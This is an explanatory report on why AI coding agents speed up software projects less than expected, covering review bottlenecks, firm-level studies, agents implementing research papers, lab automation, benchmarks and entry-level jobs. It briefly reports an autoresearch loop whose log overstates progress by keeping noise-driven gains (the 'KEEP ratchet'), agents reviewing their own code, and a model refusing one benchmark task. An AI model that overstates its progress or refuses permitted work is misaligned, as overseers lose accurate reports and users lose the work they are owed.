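The robot breaks even when a failure costs $50. If a failure costs $200, the robot needs a success rate of 99.75% to break even, which is an average of two and a half failures a day.

The figures in both rows hold only if somebody notices the failures. If a loose card looks the same as a seated one, a worker has to inspect all 1,000 cards, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. The success rate is still 99%, but the inspection uses up most of the saving. A company may therefore gain more from a reliable alarm than from another half percentage point of accuracy.

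An agent can measure the success rate and do this arithmetic once it has the costs. It can't get the costs from the paper.

Establishing a high success rate also takes many trials. *RecSys Factory* (2026), a project on recommender systems, tested whether a gain in one business line would survive disturbances, and it did in all 20 trials. The paper gives 83.9% as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that result. With no failures in n trials, the lower end is n/(n + 3.84), so a company would need about 380 trials in a row without a failure to raise it to 99%.

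### Why faster coding speeds up a project less than expected

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to estimate what a program gains when one part of it runs faster. It applies equally to the stages of a project:

```
S = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/s)
```

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, s is how many times faster that part has become, and S is the speed-up of the whole. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and an agent makes it ten times faster:

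```
S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 / 0.64 = 1.56
```

A ten-week project now takes 6.4 weeks. If coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

After that, faster coding saves almost no more time, and speeding up the other stages helps more. Suppose testing and review together took 20% of the original time. Making them twice as fast as well would raise S to 1 / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.04), or 1.85. But some stages can't be shortened much. For example, a live test may need two weeks of customer traffic, however quickly the agent wrote the code.

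The law also assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but faster coding can lengthen them because reviewers have more to read. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that AI shortens the average task but produces more cases that take very long, such as a plausible change that turns out to be wrong. While a reviewer works out the problem, easy changes wait in the queue. If review took 10% of the original time and became 49% longer, S in the example would fall from 1.56 to 1.45.

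### What happened to review at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026) measured the 49% in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using about 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. The data ran from January 2021 to March 2026 and came from an analytics platform that firms use to follow their engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how each adopter changed with how firms that had not adopted yet changed.

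The comparison works only if the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because much of the timing depended on how long each firm's security checks, legal approval and pilots took. But a firm that expects to grow may hurry through those steps, which would make the tools look more useful than they are.

Coding agents increased the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the main code. They had much less effect on finished work, which Chen and Stratton measured by counting resolved tickets in Jira, a task tracker. The table shows estimates from the study's August 2026 version and from a November update with five more months of data. The August review figures come from an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026),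 and the November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version, 718 firms | November update, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tickets | No clear change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time a pull request spends in review | +49% | +56.1% |
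| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August version also showed that reviewers asked for changes to nearly twice as large a share of pull requests, so the code needed more correction as well as being greater in volume. Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff.

The November estimate for finished work is just above the highest value consistent with the August data. Agents may have become better at producing work that passes review, or the difference may be due to the change in the sample. Either way, finished work grew much less than code did.

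Woodruff, a software developer, had argued a few days earlier that overloaded teams approve AI-written code without properly reading it. He withdrew that claim after reading the update, because reviews had become longer and the number of bug reports per developer had not clearly changed. He now sees the review queue as a sign that review works, since people catch the faults and send the code back. He cautions that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor measure of outages.

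Hiring reviewers alone can't remove the queue. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. This probably makes published methods harder to adopt than ordinary features, because when an agent writes the code from an outside paper, nobody at the company knows the code at first, and perhaps nobody has read the paper closely.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found similar results in different data. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, they made 180% more commits (saved changes to code), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Autonomous agents don't add to the increase in releases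 because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any. The data doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where many research methods would end up.

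### Who fixes agents' code after the merge?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined what happens after a project accepts an agent's code. They collected 6,774 pull requests written by five coding agents and merged into popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They compared these with 5,044 merged pull requests that people had written in the same repositories.

They then looked for later changes that repaired the earlier ones. A candidate had to follow within 30 days, be labeled as a fix, and edit at least one of the same files. An LLM judge then classified whether each candidate corrected the original change or only edited the same file. Among the agents' pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. A person checked 60 of the confirmed fixes and found that 54 were correct.

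The comparison with people covers a shorter period for which the researchers had both kinds of pull request:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same repository, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). A team that merged 1,000 changes would make about 37 fixes if agents had written them and about 23 if people had. Half of the fixes came within a week.

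When agents' changes needed fixing, the same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes, people wrote 27.4%, and other agents wrote the rest. These figures don't show who found the faults. A user may have reported the problem and an engineer may have passed it to the agent, so the 69.6% doesn't show that agents monitor their own code and repair it unprompted.

The study covers agents from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes on changes of the same size. But engineers now give them larger jobs, which carried more risk in this data. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. The 30-day limit also misses failures that take longer to appear, such as a model whose accuracy declines as its users change.

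Light review may explain part of the difference from the 655 firms in Chen and Stratton's November update, where bug reports showed no clear change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in open-source projects had no recorded human review. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that *DORA*, a long-running research programme on software delivery, found in 2025 that organisations that used more AI delivered more software but less stably. The *DORA* study is observational, so it doesn't show that AI caused the instability.

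### Published methods in production

There are few public accounts of agents taking published methods into production. The most detailed come from recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, products or posts to show each user. These systems suit agents because companies already measure success with A/B tests, in which they show the new version to a random share of users, keep the old version for a similar group, and compare what people do.

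*AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a recent paper on recommendation, breaks its method into components, adds them to a standard model called RankMixer, and trains and tests the result on four public datasets. Lao and colleagues conclude that the agent can faithfully turn a range of published designs into working code. Because every method runs on the same base model, the test shows how well each idea works with RankMixer but doesn't establish whether the agent could reproduce the original paper's results.

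The project then moved to production work. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) covers ten days in which one agent proposed improvements to the company's models and another wrote and ran the code. The agent used the evaluation code from the company's platform without changing it. The first agent delivered 262 proposals from 886 attempts. The researchers checked 200 of these and found that 177 had produced a measurement they could verify. A verified measurement may still show that the idea failed, so these numbers describe how much testing the agents can do, not how many ideas reached users.

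*AutoLR* (2026), another recommender project, got as far as launches. It reports 1,586 completed evaluations and nine launch reviews, or about one review for every 176 evaluations. A launch review is the company's record of how a candidate performed with live users. Agents proposed and debated changes, wrote the code and ran the offline tests. Engineers picked the candidates to try on users, and people controlled the A/B tests and the full release.

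The same project found a fault that can affect any autoresearch loop. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and measurement noise makes 5% of them look like improvements. The agent will accept about five, and each becomes the new baseline. The log then shows five steps of progress, although a rerun of the final version would score about the same as the original. *AutoLR* calls this the KEEP ratchet. An engineer can catch it by retesting the original and final versions side by side before launch.

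Other teams also limit what agents may do on a live system. *RecSys Factory* ran for 78 days in three business lines and allowed agents to act only at set decision points. In one business line, reported gains ranged from 10% to 45% across user groups, but the researchers warn that this range shows variation between groups and that no group's gain has a confidence interval. In *A/B Agent* (2026), strategies written by an agent ran on 10% of real traffic, against a control group of the same size. The test tracked the metric the company wanted to raise and guardrail metrics that must not get worse, and people had to choose both in advance.

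*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) extends the use of agents to a commercial search engine's ranking models. The agents propose ideas, write code, train the models, analyse the results and decide what to try next, with experts involved along the way.

It is often hard to tell from such accounts how much people contributed. *MLE Agents* (2026), on another large recommender system, has an appendix that separates the agent's changes from human design and steering. If more companies did this, outsiders could judge how much of a launch to credit to the agent. The launched product may also use a heavily modified version of the paper's method, because a company launches whatever does best in its own tests.

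Agents have made less progress in factories and other industrial settings. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) surveys 88 reported systems and places 66 of them between laboratory validation and demonstration, short of operational use.

### Are these hurdles shrinking?

Some engineers think the later stages were always the main constraint. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release processes delayed software before agents arrived, and faster coding only adds to the work waiting at those stages. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do.

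Demirer and colleagues' model gives this view some theoretical support. They estimate that AI-written code and later human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. With an elasticity that low, even unlimited free code increases finished software by only a limited amount.

But the estimate covers the tools of 2022 to 2026, and the researchers expect it to change. They write that the constraint could loosen if models produce code that needs less review or take over some of the later stages. Demirer also told Eastwood that much of the delay comes from workflows designed before AI, such as slow approvals, which companies can change.

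Agents already do some code review. GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, according to *Agentic Code Review*. In Chen and Stratton's data, 80% of firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but agents reviewed only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of the comments.

Jellyfish, whose platform supplied that data, tried AI review on its own team. Developers who used it merged about twice as many pull requests, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours from start to finish, compared with 5.5 hours for other developers. Jellyfish thinks the larger number of changes competed for the same human reviewers. Developers chose whether to use the tool, so existing differences between the two groups probably explain some of the difference in output.

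Agents that review code also have to judge it correctly, and the five models that Cuadron and Gupta tested did barely better than guessing. Companies still use agents for review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations have agents review code that the same agents wrote. Only 14% had clear standards that they applied consistently to AI-written code. The survey's sponsor sells AI review tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that review is a problem.

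The disagreement greatly affects forecasts. Woodruff reports two simulations from Chen and Stratton's November update. In one, review continues at its current pace, and software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. In the other, review speeds up as much as coding has, and output rises by 341.4%.

The hurdles that agents can test against a fixed target, such as integration, response times and known security flaws, will probably shrink fastest. Review is harder to predict because a firm can speed it up either by making changes smaller and easier to understand or by letting one model approve another's work. Woodruff points out that approval times fall in both cases, and that a firm may need months to find out which kind of improvement it has made.

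## Which decisions still need an engineer, and for how long?

Agents can now write most of the code for a paper and run many of its experiments, so people are left mainly with the decisions around that work. Engineering judgement means making a decision when no available test can give the answer in time. Implementing a paper requires it at four points:

1. Choosing the paper. A company that wants faster answers from its chat service could implement speculative decoding, switch to a smaller model or store common answers. It has to choose before it knows which would work best for its users.
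2. Setting the target. Someone has to turn "faster" into a measurement and a number, such as 1.5 times as fast at the busiest hour.
3. Deciding whether to trust the result. When an agent reports a speed-up of 2.9 times, someone has to decide whether it ran the right experiment and whether a second run would agree.
4. Accepting the risk. Testing never rules out every failure, so someone has to decide that the remaining risk is small enough, and answer for the outcome.

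A decision stops requiring judgement once someone builds a quick, reliable test for it. Choosing a learning rate used to take experience, but an autoresearch loop can now try a hundred settings overnight.

### How the AI labs divide the work

Engineers at the companies that develop AI models now write little of their code by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

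Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, gives a much lower estimate of progress. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised the researchers. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

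Amdahl's law explains part of the gap between 45 times the code and twice the pace, since coding was only one part of the work. Another possible reason came up in a LessWrong discussion that Thomas Kwa of METR opened in a personal capacity. Faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team may find good ones only about as often as before.

Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

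Agents have also run a whole research project on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

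Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Other labs seem to keep similar decisions for people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of four frontier labs that found no sign of agents deciding research agendas or budgets.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can recognise a wrong turn. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. The rise over five months is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't mean that Claude usually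 chooses better than a researcher, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly.

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The word "led" needs some care, and Campbell (2026) puts the verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

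Staff estimates are no firmer. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from an earlier Anthropic risk report, and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

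In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The result covers only one task, which had a clear score. Because the pilot compared two models, it also doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

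### How researchers and developers check AI-written code

Unlike a lab's own engineers, a university research-software team works on code that other people bring it. *Can an AI-Coding Agent Replace an RSE?* describes how agents are changing that job. Harwood, who wrote it, heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, where engineers help researchers turn short scripts into software that others can rely on. Researchers can now generate a working script themselves, but Harwood's engineers would still ask whether it makes its assumptions explicit, handles unusual inputs and protects sensitive data, and whether anyone will understand it after the student who made it leaves.

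Many researchers don't have such a team and check the code themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed accounts from 527 researchers, each describing one recent task. Of these researchers, 52.8% described running the code. Others read it or looked at its output and plots. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

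Running the code catches crashes but not plausible wrong numbers, and researchers often don't know the right number. O'Brien and colleagues also found that people's confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they described. People who trusted the tool, or their own programming, also tended to trust their checking. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more than the AI.

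The accounts come mostly from American universities and date from July and August 2025, when fewer researchers used agents. They may also understate how much checking people did, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks that people mentioned.

Professional developers don't seem to have become more careless since they started using agents. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after they adopted agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. After adopting agents, the developers put in about the same coding effort and tested their work a little more. Their descriptions of proposed changes also became 76.8% longer, but that is weak evidence of care because an agent can write a long description.

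Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in the projects with agents, but also in those that didn't use them. Without that comparison group, Awan might have attributed the change to the agents.

Developers may not notice how AI changes their work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined two years of activity logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62. AI users reported higher productivity and little other change, but the logs showed much more editing and increasing switching between tasks. Engineers' own accounts of which decisions they still make may therefore also be unreliable.

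### The case for engineers as specifiers, verifiers and owners

Harwood thinks agents will make engineers more important. In his view, agents make implementation cheaper "but they do not make judgement cheaper". Someone still has to decide what code should exist, how to structure and test it, and how it will support the research over time. He compares agents to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, which changed what programmers do without removing the need for programmers.

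Other engineers expect senior developers to spend more time on the environment agents work in. In *State of Play*, a talk at QCon London, Böckeler (2026) calls this "harness engineering", which involves setting architectural limits and building checks that make it safer to let an agent write code unattended.

On this view, an engineer's lasting contribution is the specification, the tests and responsibility for the system, because an agent can rewrite the code at any time. The reproduction studies give this view some support, since agents on the SPINT project ran their experiments much better when they had a clear target.

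The best objection is that people may not keep an advantage at these jobs. Harwood's argument depends on reviewers who can tell good code from plausible code, and few of the researchers in the survey described checks that could distinguish the two. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on its website.

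Agents are also getting better at vague assignments. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, so the 76% figure may be too high. The comparison with compilers is weak here because compilers don't generate ideas for what to build.

### The case that judgement is being automated

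The strongest evidence that agents are acquiring judgement comes from the benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, but measures only the last two.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports back. A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. Every run uses the same coding agent, so the score depends on the tested model's choice of experiments, not its programming skill.

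The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task set the human standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

```
compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

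expert reaches the score after 23 hours, model after 10:    23 / 10 = 2.3
```

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from the whole comparison barely changed the result.

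Models' final scores, the best they reach within the budget, have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months. Models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result.

However, every *TasteVal* task has a score to maximise, which the researcher sees after each experiment. A company implementing a paper often has to decide what the score should be. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the metric and the practice data on four tasks, and Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall isn't statistically significant. The 0.54 is also probably too low, because the human experts used for comparison could still see the metric. If Opus 5.5 lost half its multiplier too, it would still be about level with the experts. At the current rate of improvement, models would make up for a halving in about three months.

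In almost every hidden-metric run, both models tested set their own targets by building practice tests. The older one, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly split these off from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Models may therefore get better at setting targets with each generation.

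Models were weaker at deciding whether a result was real. In their first experiment, the strongest human experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An engineer can set up a harness to require repeated runs, so this gap may be one of the easier ones to close.

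None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The test therefore doesn't show that people are more original, at least not within 40 GPU-hours.

### Can agents choose what to try?

*TasteVal* gives every model its problem, so it doesn't test the first decision on the list, choosing which paper is worth implementing. Other studies come closer, including *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to predict, before anyone tried an idea, how much it would change a program's score. The 269 ideas came from three AI models and covered eight past data-science competitions on Kaggle.

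Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether an idea would raise or lower the score 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under simple statistical assumptions, the idea it ranked highest would have about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one. Its predictions are useful for ordering a long list of ideas, but the team would still have to run the experiments. Choosing a paper is probably harder, because an agent can't see code it hasn't written yet.

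Kanke tested how well agents choose follow-up experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. Other agents then tried to carry out every experiment. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but it wasn't measurably better than the first experiment the agent had written down.

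Agents can produce many worthwhile proposals, but Kanke measured little benefit from the agents' own ranking of them. AI auditors judged which proposals were valuable, and the sample was only seven papers, so Kanke could have missed a modest ranking skill.

### What longer time horizons show

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how quickly agents are improving. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

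Reanalyses support the trend more than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the estimates after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. A model can therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

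Work inside companies gives much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about a year and a half:

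```
log2(33) = 5.04 doublings        5.04 * 3.6 months = 18 months
```

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. If so, the delay is getting longer. Real projects are messier than benchmark tasks because their goals are unclear, they depend on other people, and their answers are harder to check.

METR's update included some work of that kind. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, and the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is close to setting the target for a product, so the first result is probably the most direct evidence that the second decision still needs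 a person. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### What a proof can settle

If a computer can check a proof that a program is correct, nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the program. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

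A proof establishes only the property that somebody states. One of the new proofs guarantees that single-threaded versions of test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover multithreaded programs, larger inputs or other kinds of error.

Speculative decoding shows how a correct proof can miss what a company wants. The paper promises that the method leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Let p be the large model's probability for a token, q the small model's, and R the chance that the large model rejects the guess, which equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. Then the chance that the program outputs token x is:

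```
kept guesses         q(x) * min(1, p(x)/q(x))        =  min(p(x), q(x))
replaced guesses     R * max(0, p(x) - q(x)) / R     =  max(0, p(x) - q(x))
total                                                =  p(x)
```

A proof checker could confirm each step of the proof that the output distribution is unchanged, but this wouldn't show that the method is fast. The distribution stays the same under a much slower rule that keeps a guess only when both models draw the same token, or in a program that ignores the small model. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while GPUs round their results.

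An engineer would have to add a requirement for speed, and only measurement can show whether it is met, because speed depends on the company's hardware and traffic. Proofs that are easy to produce could still remove much of the checking from the third decision, whether to trust a result. But they make the second decision, setting the target, more important, because an agent can perfectly satisfy a badly chosen property.

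### The case that organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how soon its effects arrive. On their account, engineers' decisions will pass to agents only as fast as companies, laws and professions adapt. They describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

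*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, fits this account well. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged code changes within a year. The company did not limit its staff's use of AI tools.

Output barely changed when the order came. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing as they gained experience. The company approached its target only after ten months. The gains were mostly in newer projects, with almost none in older code. AI users did not clearly gain more after any of the three major model releases during the study.

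If model capability determined the pace, a better model should have produced a visible jump. But the company's records don't show which model each developer used, so a gradual switch to better models could also look like growing experience.

The objection is that organisational limits can change, and at the same company they changed quickly. Code review was its main constraint, as it is at other firms, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more changes than human reviewers did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes.

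Nobody had shown in advance that the automated reviewers had good judgement. The company gave them the work because there was too much for people to do, and the basic quality measures didn't get worse. He and colleagues regard the company as unusually favourable to AI, so others will probably move more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform, which assumes that institutions can change.

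### Which decisions are likely to go first?

People will probably hand over routine decisions about whether to trust a result before they hand over the other three. Harnesses can require repeated runs, proofs can cover some properties, and an independent auditor can compare an agent's run with the paper, as in *RECLAIM*. An engineer would then look only at cases where these checks disagree. Agents are improving fast enough on checkable work that this could happen within a year or two at companies that want it. For now, unchecked reimplementations are common enough that an engineer should still make the comparison with the paper.

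Engineers and agents will probably share the decision of which paper to implement. Agents can already rank ideas better than chance, and trying several candidates is often cheaper than arguing about them. A company that can afford to implement and test five papers needs less judgement to choose one. This approach works for a chat service, where a test may take hours, but less well for a robot that needs weeks of physical trials.

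How long engineers will be needed to set the target is harder to forecast. The target depends on what a company and its customers want, which no benchmark contains. But models that can ask good questions or build a realistic practice test may take over much of the work of drafting it. A person would still approve the target, and could do so badly.

Better models alone won't transfer the responsibility for a failure. The agents' terms of service currently place it on the user, and changing that would require new contracts, insurance or law. But an agent can still effectively make a decision that carries an engineer's name and that the company is responsible for, as happens when a manager approves a change without reading it.

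### Jobs and entry-level work

Employment figures from 2026 don't yet show a fall in demand for engineers. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported little sign of AI in British or American statistics, and a rise in software-engineering adverts on the jobs site Indeed. Such statistics lag behind the technology, according to Becker, a METR researcher quoted there. Adverts also count openings rather than hires, and much stronger agents have come out since February.

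Chen and Stratton also found no clear effect on jobs, but their data can't rule out a fall in total staff of up to 2.9%, and even a large cut in graduate hiring could cause a smaller fall than that. If a firm with 200 employees usually hires ten graduates a year and this year hires five, it has halved its graduate hiring, but its total staff is only 2.5% smaller than it would have been.

Junior roles are worth watching closely. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from small, specified tasks, such as fixing a broken export button, to designing their own approach to a goal, and finally to deciding which problems are worth solving. Agents are best at the small, specified tasks, so a company that assigns these to agents removes the work through which people learned to make the larger decisions.

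The evidence on juniors who already have jobs is more encouraging, at least on output. He and colleagues found no clear difference between senior and junior developers in how much AI increased their output. But they also cite research in which the ability to check and debug AI's work remained concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap. The research survey is consistent with this, since less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves.

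Informal learning may shrink as well. One Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for help with scripts, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who already know the code do most of the reviewing at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and people usually get to know code by working on it. If fewer juniors do that work, firms could run short of reviewers some years from now, even if demand for senior engineers stays high.

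None of these studies measured junior hiring. Payroll records broken down by age and role would be a better test, but they would have to cover several years, because firms often respond to a new technology by slowing recruitment before they cut staff. Reproducing papers could be useful training for juniors. Each paper reports a known result, so a beginner can judge an agent's attempt against it and then compare that judgment with an expert's.
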